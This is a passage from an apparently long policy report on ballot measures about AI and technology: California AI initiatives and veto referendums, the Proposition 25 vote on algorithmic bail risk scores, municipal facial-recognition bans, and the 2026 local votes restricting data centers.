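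An even split on that question doesn't imply an even chance for a child-safety measure. The question covered family members of any age, and a parent who doesn't mind a spouse talking to a chatbot may feel differently about a 12-year-old. It also measured concern, not support for laws. Someone can worry about chatbots without wanting the state to regulate them, or want a safeguard against a danger that doesn't worry them personally. Californians who were unsure would also have tended to vote no, as they usually do.

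OpenAI paid for a compromise instead of campaigning against Common Sense Media's initiative or relying on its own milder one. This is some indirect evidence that it thought the stricter measure had a fair chance of passing, or that a public campaign against children's safety rules would damage it even if it won. Either belief would have made the threat credible, and neither depended on most voters already being worried about AI companions.

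### Initiatives aimed at OpenAI and other AI developers

Other people filed AI initiatives for 2026 that went well beyond chatbots but had less effect. Alexander Oldham filed two on December 1, 2025. The first would have created an AI Safety Commission with the power to license and fine AI companies and to approve or refuse plans to build more capable systems. It would also have required each company to keep a plan for monitoring its systems, shutting them down, and making sure displaced workers shared in the benefits of AI. The second would have set up a commission inside the Department of Justice to approve companies' plans for meeting any promise to serve humanity or the public interest, such as the one in OpenAI's founding charter.

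The state cleared both petitions in early February 2026, and Oldham withdrew them on February 26 (Ballotpedia, *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* and *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*). Politico reported the next day his allegation that intimidation by OpenAI was the reason. The measures had poor prospects in any case. Three weeks into signature gathering, he had at most seven weeks left before the recommended submission date, and each measure was likely to cost about $8 million.

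A third initiative came from Poornima Ramarao and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Her son, Suchir Balaji, had worked at OpenAI and died in November 2024, as Ballotpedia noted. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose charter committed it to benefiting humanity, and it was restructuring to let investors own part of it. The initiative would have created a state board able to reverse such conversions, including any since the start of 2024. It would also have required everything a charitable research organization had owned or developed to keep serving the original charitable purpose.

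This initiative was a far greater danger to OpenAI than any rule on chatbots because it could have undone the company's legal structure. It would have been a strong threat if its sponsors could have paid for a campaign. Ramarao's campaign published an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other wealthy people to pay for it. Legislators and the target company can also infer from such an appeal that the sponsor can't yet afford the signatures, so neither has much reason to bargain.

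The initiative never reached the ballot. Meanwhile, California's attorney general and OpenAI had reached an agreement that let the restructuring go ahead on condition that about a quarter of the company's assets went to a nonprofit. Voters had no part in the agreement, which did far more to determine who controls OpenAI than any measure its critics could afford to circulate.

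## Referendums that suspend a law, and the vote on algorithmic bail

A veto referendum, unlike an initiative, can suspend a law before anyone votes. Opponents of the law can therefore gain from a referendum even when they expect to lose it.

### What a delay is worth

In California, the suspension begins before officials know how many of the signatures are valid. Counties have eight business days to count the signatures on a petition. If the statewide total reaches the required number, the law is suspended, according to the California Secretary of State. It takes effect again only if too few signatures prove valid, the sponsors withdraw, or voters choose to keep it.

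The wait can last two years because, since July 2011, referendums have appeared only on general election ballots, which come every second November. Opponents of a law signed in the fall of an election year can't finish a petition in time for that year's ballot.

Suppose a governor signs a law on AI systems in September 2026, to take effect on January 1, 2027. A petition filed in December suspends it until the results of the November 2028 vote become official about a month later, so companies do not have to comply for about 23 months. Suppose the petition costs $10 million, a little less than opponents of a fast-food law raised in 2022 (Fortune, 2023). A company that pays for the petition and would have spent $20 million a year on complying saves about $38 million, for a net gain of about $28 million, even if it never runs a campaign and every voter backs the law. It breaks even if complying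 would have cost just over $5 million a year.

The calculation slightly overstates the petition's value. The delay only postpones one-time costs, such as building an age-check system. Competitors also benefit from the delay without paying for it, so a company has to persuade others in its industry to share the cost of the petition.

Industries have used referendum petitions to delay laws several times. Tobacco companies petitioned against a 2020 ban on flavored products. Voters upheld the ban in November 2022 with 63.4 percent of the vote, but by then shops had been able to sell the products for almost two more years. Plastic bag makers also delayed a 2014 ban, which voters upheld in 2016.

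Groups without an industry's money seldom gather enough signatures for a referendum. They have 90 days, and the attorney general can use up to ten of those writing the title. The Secretary of State's list shows 30 petitions from July 2011 to January 2025, of which seven gathered enough signatures. Five of the seven date from 2014 or later, and in all five an industry was challenging a law on its own business: plastic bags, bail, flavored tobacco, fast food and oil wells. Over the same years, petitions against gun laws, vaccination rules and aid in dying all fell short.

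Legislators can prevent a referendum by passing a law as an urgency statute, which takes effect at once but requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Adam's Law had enough votes for this, but the fast-food law passed the Senate with only 21 of 40, the minimum for an ordinary bill. The state constitution also bars urgency statutes from creating a new office, so legislators probably could not protect a new AI regulator this way.

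Referendums don't reach agency rules either, so business groups could not have put the privacy agency's draft on automated decisions to a vote.

### Replacing bail with a risk score

The closest thing to a statewide vote on an automated system was a referendum on bail. Under cash bail, a judge sets a sum that an arrested person must post to leave jail before trial. People who can't afford it often pay a bail company a nonrefundable fee to post it for them, and those who can't afford the fee stay in jail.

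Senate Bill 10, which Governor Jerry Brown signed in August 2018, would have abolished cash bail. Its author, Senator Bob Hertzberg, had negotiated the privacy law two months earlier. Counties would have had to use a risk-assessment tool, which turns facts such as a person's age, education and criminal record into a score that predicts whether the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. Most people with low scores would have gone free, according to LAist. Those with high scores would have stayed in jail unless they could persuade a judge to release them, and local court rules would have settled the cases in between. According to KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California*, the scores were advisory and judges would have made the final decision.

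Hertzberg told CapRadio that Brown had set conditions for signing the bill, and the resulting amendments gave judges more power to hold people before trial. Many reform groups then turned against the bill before it passed, according to a guide to the measure by SPUR, a San Francisco policy group.

The bail industry gathered the signatures for a referendum, which suspended the law and became Proposition 25 on the November 2020 ballot. About 9.4 million people, or 56.4 percent, voted no, which repealed the law.

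Proposition 25 failed even though its supporters had more money. By mid-October they had raised $13.4 million to their opponents' $10.2 million, according to the California Secretary of State (2020), and nearly all of the opponents' money went through a committee sponsored by the American Bail Association. Piedmont Exedra's *What the failure of Prop. 25 means for racial justice in California* (2020) put final spending at $15 million for supporters and $8 million for opponents. On the same ballot, the side with more money won on Proposition 22.

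Human Rights Watch and the Southern California branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted to end cash bail, but like the bail industry, they opposed the law. They expected the scores to repeat the bias in arrest records. If police arrest more people in some neighborhoods, residents there will have longer records and higher scores, even if they behave no differently from people elsewhere. The Southern California branch condemned "racist algorithms that do not improve pretrial justice", according to HuffPost. The ACLU's Northern California branch stayed neutral.

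Alice Huffman, the state NAACP president, signed the official argument against the measure. Her consulting firm took payments from ballot campaigns, including $200,000 from the bail industry's campaign, the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported. There is no sign of similar payments to Human Rights Watch or the ACLU, whose objections to the tools matched their work elsewhere.

The critics were partly right about the law's effects. The Public Policy Institute of California predicted that about 40 percent of people who were spending more than two days in jail on misdemeanor charges would get out in under 12 hours. It also predicted that 49 percent of Black people booked into jail would be held for a risk assessment, compared with 37 percent of white people. A better algorithm couldn't have closed that gap, because it would have opened before any software produced a score.

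### What the vote says about algorithms

The campaign against Proposition 25 led with the software, attacking "COMPUTER-BASED PROFILING" in its argument in the California Secretary of State's voter guide. Huffman wrote there that computer models "may be good for recommending songs and movies" but hurt communities of color when they decide who leaves jail. Supporters barely defended the tools, answering instead that judges, not algorithms, would make the decisions. Both sides evidently thought voters would dislike the idea of a machine deciding who goes free.

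EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) presented the result mainly as a rejection of the tools. That reading goes beyond the evidence, because voters had a single vote on both ending cash bail and using risk scores. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 40 want to end cash bail and accept risk scores, 25 want to end cash bail but distrust the scores, and 35 want to keep cash bail. If the last two groups vote no, the law loses 60 to 40, although 65 voters want to end cash bail and only 25 distrust the scores. The real proportions are unknown, since none of the published polls asked about the two parts separately.

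The polls show that the law lost support. In September 2019, 39 percent of voters were inclined to keep it and 32 percent to repeal it, according to a Berkeley poll cited by Walters (2019). Three months later, a survey of 1,565 likely voters, reported in KQED's *California Voters Support Ending Cash Bail, New Poll Shows*, found 50 percent for keeping it, 28 percent for repeal and 22 percent undecided. Even if every undecided voter had voted no, the law would have tied. It received 43.6 percent, so some early supporters probably changed their minds, though two polls by different firms are a rough guide.

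Experts and campaigners gave other reasons for the result in KTVU's *California retains cash bail, rejects punishment rollbacks* (2020), including the measure's place at the end of a long ballot. Hertzberg thought voters were confused about whether yes or no meant change, and that they mixed up the law with an emergency order that had set bail at zero for minor offenses during the pandemic. A general swing toward harsher punishment doesn't explain the result well, since more than six in ten voters kept lighter criminal penalties on the same day.

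The regional results also don't support the idea that hostility to software drove the vote. The Bay Area, home to much of the technology industry, voted to keep the law, while Los Angeles County rejected it 55 to 44. But the Bay Area is also very liberal, so its vote might have had nothing to do with algorithms.

The vote didn't remove risk assessment tools. *SB 10* would have made them compulsory, but *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) notes that 42 of the 46 California counties with pretrial services were already using one in 2015. After the referendum, those counties could keep using scores alongside cash bail, both of which the civil-rights critics had opposed.

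The repeal also made a second attempt harder. Legislators can't pass a substantially similar law after voters have rejected one, and Assemblyman Rob Bonta, who wanted to end cash bail, predicted a "chilling effect" on similar proposals. The state supreme court restricted cash bail instead. In March 2021 it ruled that judges must consider what a defendant can afford when setting bail. The case was brought by Kenneth Humphrey, who had spent months in jail over the theft of $5 and a bottle of cologne.

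### The fast-food deal

Restaurant chains used a referendum to renegotiate a law, whereas the bail industry wanted a vote, or at least was willing to have one. In September 2022 Governor Newsom signed AB 257, which set up a ten-member council to write wage and workplace rules for fast-food chains. The council could have raised the industry's minimum wage to $22 an hour in 2023, when the state minimum was $15.50.

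Opponents filed their referendum the next day and had submitted 1,004,492 signatures by December 5, according to Ballotpedia's *California Fast Food Restaurant Minimum Wage and Labor Regulations Referendum (2024)*. State officials still planned to enforce the law from January 1 while counties checked the signatures. The chains sued, and a Sacramento judge blocked the law on December 30 and again on January 13, according to Proskauer's *Court Puts New Controversial Fast Food Worker Law on Hold* (2023). The referendum qualified later that month.

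The delay was worth far more to the chains than the petition cost. California had about 361,000 fast-food and counter workers, earning an average of $15.61 an hour. If half of them worked 25 hours a week for covered chains, raising their pay to $22 would have cost about $1.5 billion a year, and a $10 million petition would have paid for itself in under three days. The council might have chosen a lower wage or taken months to act, and chains would have passed some of the cost on to customers. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the petition paid for itself within a month.

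Unions and legislators responded with threats of their own. A new bill, AB 1228, would have made companies such as McDonald's legally responsible for their franchisees' violations. Legislators also restored funding to the Industrial Welfare Commission, a dormant agency with the power to set wages in many industries. The National Restaurant Association's *QSR Legislative Agreement* listed the commission among the dangers to the industry, partly because the industry couldn't refer the commission's decisions to the ballot.

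By the end of September 2023 the chains' committee had raised $71.7 million, about two-thirds of it from Chipotle, In-N-Out, Chick-fil-A and McDonald's, and had spent $21.5 million. The association expected the full campaign to cost more than $120 million. AB 1228's author, Chris Holden, said the approaching ballot fight and his follow-up bill had made a compromise possible, according to QSR Magazine's *Fast Food Chains, Officials Reach Deal in California Wage Battle*. The two sides announced a deal on September 11, and legislators rewrote AB 1228 to carry it out (California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, 2023).

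| | AB 257 (suspended) | AB 1228 (the deal) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | Council could set up to $22 in 2023 | $20 from April 1, 2024 |
| Yearly raises | Up to 3.5 percent or inflation, whichever is lower | The same |
| Chains covered | 100 or more locations nationwide | More than 60 |
| Other workplace rules | Council writes them | Council develops them, but the state labor commissioner must issue them |
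| Higher city wages for fast food alone | Allowed | Barred |
| Workers' right to sue over retaliation | Triple lost pay | Dropped |

Unions also gave up trying to make the chains liable for franchise owners, and legislators took back the commission's funding. Workers still got a raise of more than a quarter over the 2023 minimum, without the risk of losing everything in a vote. The industry got a lower wage, 15 months' delay and protection from cities. Customers and voters were not directly involved in the deal, but unlike the soda companies, the chains were at least bargaining over the law they had challenged.

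The chains could withdraw their referendum only because the law extending the withdrawal rule to referendums had taken effect on September 8, three days before the announcement, and had voided the referendum's certificate. AB 1228 applied only if the chains withdrew by January 1, 2024, and they did so three days before that deadline.

Sponsors of a referendum can now also file a withdrawal that takes effect only if a particular bill becomes law, and that lapses if legislators amend the bill afterward. This addresses the distrust that made Alastair Mactaggart wait for the governor's signature in 2018. A majority of the sponsors can withdraw a referendum after filing, so one holdout can't keep it on the ballot.

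The withdrawal rule also lets sponsors get most of the delay from a referendum without a public vote. The oil companies dropped their referendum in June 2024, after it had suspended a 2022 law on new wells for more than a year.

### No referendum against an AI law so far

No AI company or trade group is known to have filed or publicly threatened a referendum against an AI law in any state. The California Secretary of State's list of referendums up to January 2025 contains none, and none has come to light since. A lobbyist could have made such a threat in private.

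Cost probably did not stop AI companies from seeking a referendum, since the $10 million that OpenAI committed to its chatbot initiative would have paid for a petition. But the companies have had other ways to fight state laws, such as the lobbying that preceded the veto of AB 1064. By September 2025 the industry had launched three political committees that could spend over $100 million, largely on state races, according to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025). A defender of Colorado's 2024 AI law complained to PYMNTS that Elon Musk had chosen to fight it in court.

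A referendum would also have drawn attention to laws that are awkward to oppose in public. The 90-day petition period for Adam's Law ends around December 9, 2026, and a company that suspended a law named after a teenager who died would damage its reputation. OpenAI and its largest competitors also helped negotiate the law.

A law requiring AI developers to get a license before releasing a system would be a more likely target. It would cost developers money every year, and it might pass too narrowly to qualify as an urgency statute. A two-year suspension would also be worth more to developers than it was to restaurants, because developers would probably have replaced most of the systems legislators had in mind by the time voters upheld the law.

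## Local votes on police technology and data centers

The bail referendum put risk scores to a vote as one part of a larger law. Two cities have voted directly on whether their government should use a particular kind of software at all. Since then, most local votes on AI have been about data centers. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 of these local measures and favored restrictions in 40 of them.

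### Facial recognition in two cities

In August 2020 the city council of Portland, Maine, banned city officials from using facial recognition. Michael Kebede, policy counsel at the ACLU of Maine, regretted in the group's *Portland City Council Unanimously Passes Face Surveillance Ban* that the council had not passed a stronger version, which would have let people sue. The Sun Journal reported that a local branch of the Democratic Socialists of America had put those enforcement provisions on the November ballot as one of five measures.

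Voters approved the measure, Question B, by 65 to 35 percent. It replaced the council's ordinance and barred any repeal for five years, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2020), a group that wants to limit federal power. The ban on repeal expired in late 2025.

Question B forbids city employees to use facial recognition or any information that comes from it, so Portland's police can't ask another agency to identify a face and then use the answer. Anyone the city scans illegally can claim $100 per violation or $1,000, whichever is greater, according to Law Street Media's *Portland, Maine Voters Ban The Use Of Facial Recognition By Public Officials*. They can also recover attorney's fees, which probably matters more, because few people would hire a lawyer to win $1,000. The city must suppress evidence it obtains illegally, and it can suspend or fire employees who break the rule. Private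 businesses can still use the technology.

Councils in Boston, Oakland and San Francisco had banned facial recognition without a popular vote, and Portland's council had also accepted a ban. Portland's voters added a way to enforce it, the same kind of provision that legislators cut back in California's 2018 privacy deal.

Voters in Bellingham, Washington, rejected their city council's advice and banned the city from using facial recognition and predictive policing software. The ban, Initiative 2, was one of four initiatives for which a group called People First Bellingham gathered signatures in 2021. In the City of Bellingham's *Resolution Opposing 2021 Initiative Measures* (2021), the council urged residents to reject all four. Initiative 2 passed by 16,560 votes to 12,405, with 57 percent of the vote, according to The Front, a student newspaper.

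The Bellingham Municipal Code defines predictive policing technology as software that predicts information or trends about crime, including who is likely to commit one and where. This definition clearly covers a program that scores individuals, and it is broad enough that it might also cover a simple forecast of next month's burglaries by neighborhood. The ban on facial recognition exempts doors and devices that recognize authorized people who have consented.

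Bellingham's initiative also addressed a weakness in such laws, that people rarely know when software has identified them. If the city uses either technology inadvertently, it must publish a report and, within 30 days, send a notice by registered mail to everyone it identified. Bellingham Municipal Code's *Use of facial recognition technology in criminal or civil proceedings is unlawful* bars the city from using illegally obtained data, or evidence derived from it, in court.

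Neither ban seems to have led to a publicized lawsuit. Officials may be complying, or nobody may have caught them breaking the rules. Both laws bind only the city, so county sheriffs and federal agents working there can still use the software.

### Digital integrity in Switzerland

Voters in two Swiss cantons have added general digital rights to their constitutions. In June 2023, about 94 percent of voters in Geneva approved a right to "digital integrity," and in November 2024, about 91 percent in Neuchâtel approved a similar right. Both cantons' parliaments had proposed the amendments, and amending a cantonal constitution requires a popular vote.

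Geneva's text covers online security, a life offline, the right to be forgotten and protection from abusive processing of personal data. It does not expressly mention decisions made by machines, although the protection from abusive processing might cover some. A Pirate Party initiative in the canton of Zurich expressly included a right not to be judged by a machine.

These majorities are so large partly because the texts forbid so little. Geneva voters did not have to choose between privacy and a particular police tool, as Bellingham voters did, or between privacy and a tax office program or welfare check. The right can apply to technologies that nobody had thought of in 2023, but legislators and judges will decide what it requires.

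### How local voters can block a data center

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and their power and cooling equipment. Demand for AI has driven construction of the largest kind, known as hyperscale. Residents near proposed sites worry about electricity and water use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and the loss of farmland. Cities and counties control much of what a developer needs, especially zoning and tax breaks, so voters who can use initiatives or veto referendums have several ways to intervene.

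| Tool | Example from 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Veto referendum on rezoning land | Wilmington, Ohio: four parcels for a $6 billion project | About 80 percent rejected each rezoning |
| Cap on power demand | Sunbury, Ohio: no data center of 25 megawatts or more | Passed |
| Complete ban | Piqua, Ohio | Passed two to one |
| Voter approval of public financing | Port Washington, Wisconsin: tax districts of $10 million or more | Passed with 66 percent |
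| Financial conditions | Perry, Ohio: a bond to back promises of tax revenue | Passed with more than 87 percent |
| Advisory question | A New Jersey community: support for data centers | Voters opposed them |

Ohio campaigners chose 25 megawatts as the line between a manageable data center and an industrial one. A site drawing that much power around the clock uses 219,000 megawatt-hours a year, about as much as 20,000 American homes. Many developers of AI data centers want to build well above the line, according to MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation for companies. Some news reports on the Ohio measures give the figure as "25 megawatts a month", which is meaningless because a megawatt is already a rate of electricity use.

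### From Port Washington to November

Port Washington, a city of about 12,000 people near Milwaukee, appears to have held the country's first referendum against data centers (Katzenberger, 2026, *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum*). The company Vantage was planning a large data center campus there, with President Trump's backing. On April 7, 2026, residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval for large tax incremental districts.

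In such a district, a city pays for the roads and sewers that a project needs and recovers the money from the additional property tax the project generates. Schools and the county usually don't get their share of that additional tax until the city has recovered its costs. Under the new rule, Port Washington's voters must approve any district with a base value of at least $10 million or project costs above that amount. The rule's text, as given in Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, doesn't mention data centers, so the rule could also delay a factory or a housing development. It does not forbid a data center whose developer doesn't need this funding.

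In June, voters in Monterey Park, a city in Los Angeles County, approved a data center ban that the city council had placed on the ballot. MultiState had reported before the vote that the measure was already discouraging construction. By August 11, voters across the country had decided four data center measures and favored tighter limits each time, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval and other conditions* (2026).

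The November results followed the same pattern on a much larger scale. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures and Illinois had seven. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. In Boulder City, Nevada, residents refused to allow data centers in the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area, a tract within the city limits. Janesville, Wisconsin, now requires voter approval for any project costing more than $450 million on one undeveloped industrial site.

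Across all the contests, 77 percent of voters opposed data center development, according to Mahoney (2026), *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Mahoney writes that every measure except Harwood's either banned data centers or halted planned ones. This overstates the measures' legal effect, because the New Jersey votes and several in Illinois were advisory, so councils can ignore them.

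The places that voted were also not a random sample, because citizens' petitions produced more than half of the measures and people usually petition against projects they dislike. But a Gallup poll published in May found that about 70 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their area, and in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new ones. Selection may explain why restrictions won by such large margins, but they would probably have won in most other places too.

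### Ohio's local victories and its stalled statewide ban

All 21 Ohio measures, in 18 communities, went against data centers. Thirteen of these communities voted on bans or strict limits, two townships on zoning to protect farmland, and the rest on particular projects or conditions (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). In Trenton, near Cincinnati, a ban won 80 to 20.

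Piqua's voters went further, banning data centers and recalling three city commissioners who had approved a Meta data center the year before, including the mayor and vice-mayor, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. A recall is likely to worry other councils more than a ballot measure, because it removes officials from office rather than just overturning a policy.

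Nine of the local measures copied a proposed constitutional amendment that would ban data centers above 25 megawatts across the state. Its sponsor, Conserve Ohio, won approval to circulate petitions in late March and needed about 413,000 valid signatures by July 1 to put the amendment on the 2026 ballot. By June 21 the group had 76,626, roughly 18 percent of its goal, according to The Vindicator's *Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures* (2026). It postponed the campaign to 2027.

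At that pace, Conserve Ohio would reach the old target around the summer of 2027, about when signatures for that year's ballot are due, and some of the signatures will prove invalid. The target is also about to rise. Ohio requires signatures equal to 10 percent of the votes cast in the last governor's election, so every additional 100,000 voters in 2026 add 10,000 signatures to the target. The 2026 election showed how popular the cause is, but it also set a turnout record, as Kasler (2026) noted in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, which makes it harder to put the cause to a statewide vote.

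Popularity therefore didn't make up for the cost of qualifying. At about $15 per required signature, the average for 2024, a professional petition drive would have cost Conserve Ohio more than $6 million. In Trenton, residents needed 128 signatures, which a few volunteers can collect in a weekend. Groups with local supporters but little money have a better chance with local ballots than with statewide ones, which favor sponsors that can pay for signatures, as the gig companies did.

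Conserve Ohio has since asked state legislators for a 12-month moratorium before the end of 2026. Candidate elections may also push legislators toward one. Sherrod Brown won one of Ohio's Senate seats in November after making data centers central to his campaign and calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Ohioans voted on many other issues in that race, so his win is weak evidence of their views on data centers.

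### Getting to a vote

A lawsuit in Trenton concerned how many signatures a petition needed. The state constitution requires signatures from 10 percent of a city's "electors". In July, five residents submitted a petition with 336 valid signatures. The council counted all 8,197 registered voters as electors and demanded 820 signatures. The residents counted only the 1,277 people who had voted in the last city election, which put the requirement at 128.

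On September 1 the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously sided with the residents, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026). It held that another section of the constitution bases the requirement on votes cast and that the city's charter couldn't demand more. The builder of a data center campus in Trenton had joined the case on the council's side. Because Ohio cities normally hold their own elections in odd years, the court didn't require the city to use the November ballot, but the vote took place then anyway.

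The village of Ashville tried to avoid a vote on its agreement with the company EdgeConneX to cooperate on two data centers and a gas-fired power plant. When the village council approved the agreement in April, it declared the matter an emergency, which in Ohio exempts a law from referendum. The village's fiscal officer then refused to pass on a petition against the agreement.

In August the court ordered the officer to submit the referendum to the county board of elections. According to Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections* (2026), the justices held that a council must give specific reasons for declaring an emergency. Ashville had repeated the statute's general wording and added that it wanted to avoid delay, without explaining why the project couldn't wait the usual 30 days. Accepting this would have let any council exempt any deal from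 a referendum by including a similar sentence.

The officer had also argued that the agreement was an administrative action. In Ohio, as in many states, voters can overturn acts that make law but not administrative acts, which apply it. A council makes law when it rezones farmland for industry, while an official who approves a building plan because it already meets the zoning rules is applying it. The court left the question of whether the agreement was administrative to the county board of elections, which unanimously let the vote go ahead, according to WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026).

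This distinction gives developers a reason to look for land where the rules already allow data centers. A project there may never need a decision that opponents can put to a referendum. An initiative can still change the rules, but it may come too late for a project that already has its permits.

Courts elsewhere were less favorable to petitioners. In Independence, Missouri, opponents filed a petition in March against tax incentives for a data center by the company Nebius. City officials replied two days later that the charter didn't allow a referendum on the subject, and Judge Jennifer Phillips agreed later that month. Residents could still vote out the council members who approved the incentives.

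In January, the county council of Frederick County, Maryland, enlarged a data center zone near the town of Adamstown from about 1,600 acres to 2,600. Opponents needed 15,611 signatures for a referendum, and the elections board accepted 21,029. Companies and landowners with property in the zone then sued to keep the question off the ballot.

Judge James Bonifant ruled for the landowners in June. He found that the county's charter didn't allow a referendum on this zoning ordinance and that the petition was defective because it left out the color maps, according to The Daily Record's *Frederick County data center referendum case goes to MD Supreme Court* (2026). The Supreme Court of Maryland heard the appeal, *In the Matter of Frederick County Data Center Referendum Committee* (2026), on June 30 and affirmed his judgment the same day, with its reasons to follow.

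Requiring petitioners to show signers the maps makes sense, since a zoning law means little without them. But the charter objection would have blocked even a petition with no other defects, and more than 21,000 people had signed before a court ruled that they had no right to a vote.

### Petitions that worked without a vote

The Frederick petitioners may still have gained something. On July 1, the day after they lost, County Executive Jessica Fitzwater ordered officials to stop accepting or processing data center applications until the end of the year. The stated reason was a state study of the industry's effects, due in September, according to MeriTalk SLG (2026). The timing suggests that the petition mattered too, since the study was already under way and the court's decision had removed any legal need for the county to act. But a six-month pause is much less than the repeal the petitioners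 wanted, and the larger zone remained in place.

In Mason, Michigan, opponents who thought the city's data center ordinance was too weak submitted 700 signatures to overturn it. The council repealed the ordinance in March by four votes to two, before a referendum was held, but the petitioners did not clearly benefit. Mayor Russell Whipple pointed out that a referendum would have suspended the ordinance for five months, whereas with a repeal, "We can turn around and re-enact it at the next meeting."

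The petitioners got what their petition asked for, which left Mason for the time being without the rules they had considered inadequate. A veto referendum can remove a weak law but can't replace it with a stronger one, so petitioners who want a stronger law need an initiative, or at least a council that expects one.

A dispute in Marana, Arizona, raised the question of who controls a petition after it is submitted. A group called Arizonans for Responsible Development submitted about 2,800 signatures against rezoning land for a 600-acre data center campus. The town clerk rejected them because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. The group then asked to withdraw its petitions, and the clerk refused.

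Another residents' group then sued to have the signatures accepted, and a company connected with the project sued to let the sponsors withdraw. The record contains no evidence that the company offered the sponsors anything, but its lawsuit shows how valuable a withdrawal can be to a developer. The residents who sued had the same grievance as people who sign a California initiative and later see its sponsors withdraw it as part of a deal.

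In the bargaining model, a council that faces a nearly free campaign should pass almost exactly what the median voter wants. Petitions in small towns are nearly free, so the number that ended in lopsided votes is puzzling. Officials in Trenton and Ashville evidently hoped that the law would keep the question off the ballot. Some councils had also committed to developers before opposition formed, and some may have believed that the tax revenue was worth the anger.

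Many other local governments did pause data center development. Ohio had more than 125 local moratoriums on data centers by September, compared with 18 communities that voted in November. Officials may have adopted the moratoriums because ballot measures were possible, or simply because they had read the polls and expected to face voters themselves. Frederick adopted its freeze after the threat of a referendum had disappeared, which favors the second explanation there.

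### What the votes control

These measures decide where data centers are built, on what terms, and who lives beside them, but they don't govern what anyone may do with AI. A 25-megawatt cap applies equally to a building that trains a language model and one that stores films for a streaming service, and a company that can't build in Trenton can train the same model elsewhere. The votes give the public real control, but of a different kind from the Bellingham vote, which decided what the police could do with a system.

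These votes give residents only partial control even over where data centers are built. Trenton's organizers hope that their ban will keep out an 18-building Amazon campus, but it probably won't affect four Amazon buildings already under construction nearby. Sunbury residents had a possible Amazon project in mind, but its fate was still unclear after the vote. Ashville's voters rejected a deal for a campus where work had already started. Most of the deal was not legally binding, but one binding clause had exempted the project from the village's moratorium on data centers. Repealing that clause should subject the remaining work to the moratorium, unless the company can show that it already has a right to build.

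A cap may also move a project without shrinking it. Suppose a developer wants to build a 100-megawatt campus in a town that caps them at 25. It could build a quarter of the campus there, split it among four towns, or move all of it to a township with no cap. Training a large model works best with many chips close together, so a developer building for that purpose will probably move. The township then gets the noise and the tax revenue, and its residents may not have organized in time to object.

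Local bans do less to protect residents from higher electricity bills. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people he met while canvassing almost always raised utility bills and data centers. Utilities usually spread the cost of new power lines and plants over customers in a wide area. If a data center moves to the next town but stays with the same utility, the people who voted to ban it may pay nearly as much as if it had been built in their own town. A local ban works well against noise and the loss of farmland, but rules on who pays for the grid generally have to come from the state.

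Some measures aim to change the terms on which data centers are built instead of their location. In Massachusetts, a proposed statewide initiative for 2028 would require each developer to sign a contract shielding other customers from its electricity costs and to show that the local water system can meet its needs. It would also require approval by two-thirds of the local electorate, a threshold just above the 66 percent who voted for restrictions in Port Washington. Few data centers could win that much support where most residents oppose them, so the other conditions might rarely matter.

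In Upper Sandusky, an Ohio city of fewer than 7,000 people, Smartland Energy proposed a 150-megawatt gas plant that would sell power directly to a data center next door. Such a plant spares other customers some of the cost of serving the data center through the grid, but it exposes nearby residents to pollution. The city's voters banned data centers outright.

No study has yet traced where blocked projects went, so the claim that bans shift burdens to other communities remains a plausible prediction. There is some reason to believe it, because the states with the most data centers, Virginia (more than 550) followed by Texas, have no statewide initiative process. If Ohio's projects moved there, many residents would have no way to force a vote on them.

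Mahoney also writes that data centers are more likely to be in communities of color, and that Black-led groups in Memphis were fighting pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility before most of the 2026 campaigns began. Residents of a small town with a charter, few voters and time to organize can stop a project with a few hundred signatures. People in a large city need many more signatures, and often learn of a project after officials have approved it. If bans spread mainly through places where petitions are easy, they could push construction toward communities that already have the most data centers.

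### Jobs, taxes and the case for building

Developers argue that residents who reject a data center give up investment, construction jobs and property tax revenue that could pay for schools and roads. Companies plan to invest up to $40 billion in AI infrastructure in Ohio by 2030, and the project that Wilmington's voters turned down was worth $6 billion.

The case for approving a data center is strongest where a town has lost its main employer. In a Maine town of fewer than 5,000 people, local authorities unanimously approved a data center at a paper mill that had closed in 2023, and nobody came to speak for or against it. The town had lost hundreds of jobs and more than $1 million in tax revenue when the mill closed. When state legislators passed a moratorium until November 2027, Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for this project. She said a moratorium would otherwise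 have been appropriate.

That case is a good argument for deciding such questions locally, since a statewide rule would have overridden a town that wanted its data center. It also suggests that Americans will not reject every data center. A former mill site is already industrial and may have heavy power lines, so neighbors lose less when a data center is built there than when one is built on a field.

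The jobs argument for data centers weakens once construction ends, because they need few workers for their size. Massachusetts offers its sales tax exemption to data centers that cost at least $50 million and maintain 100 jobs in the state. Tax breaks also reduce the revenue that developers promise. Governor Maura Healey paused applications for the Massachusetts exemption in June 2026 until the state had stronger protections against higher utility bills.

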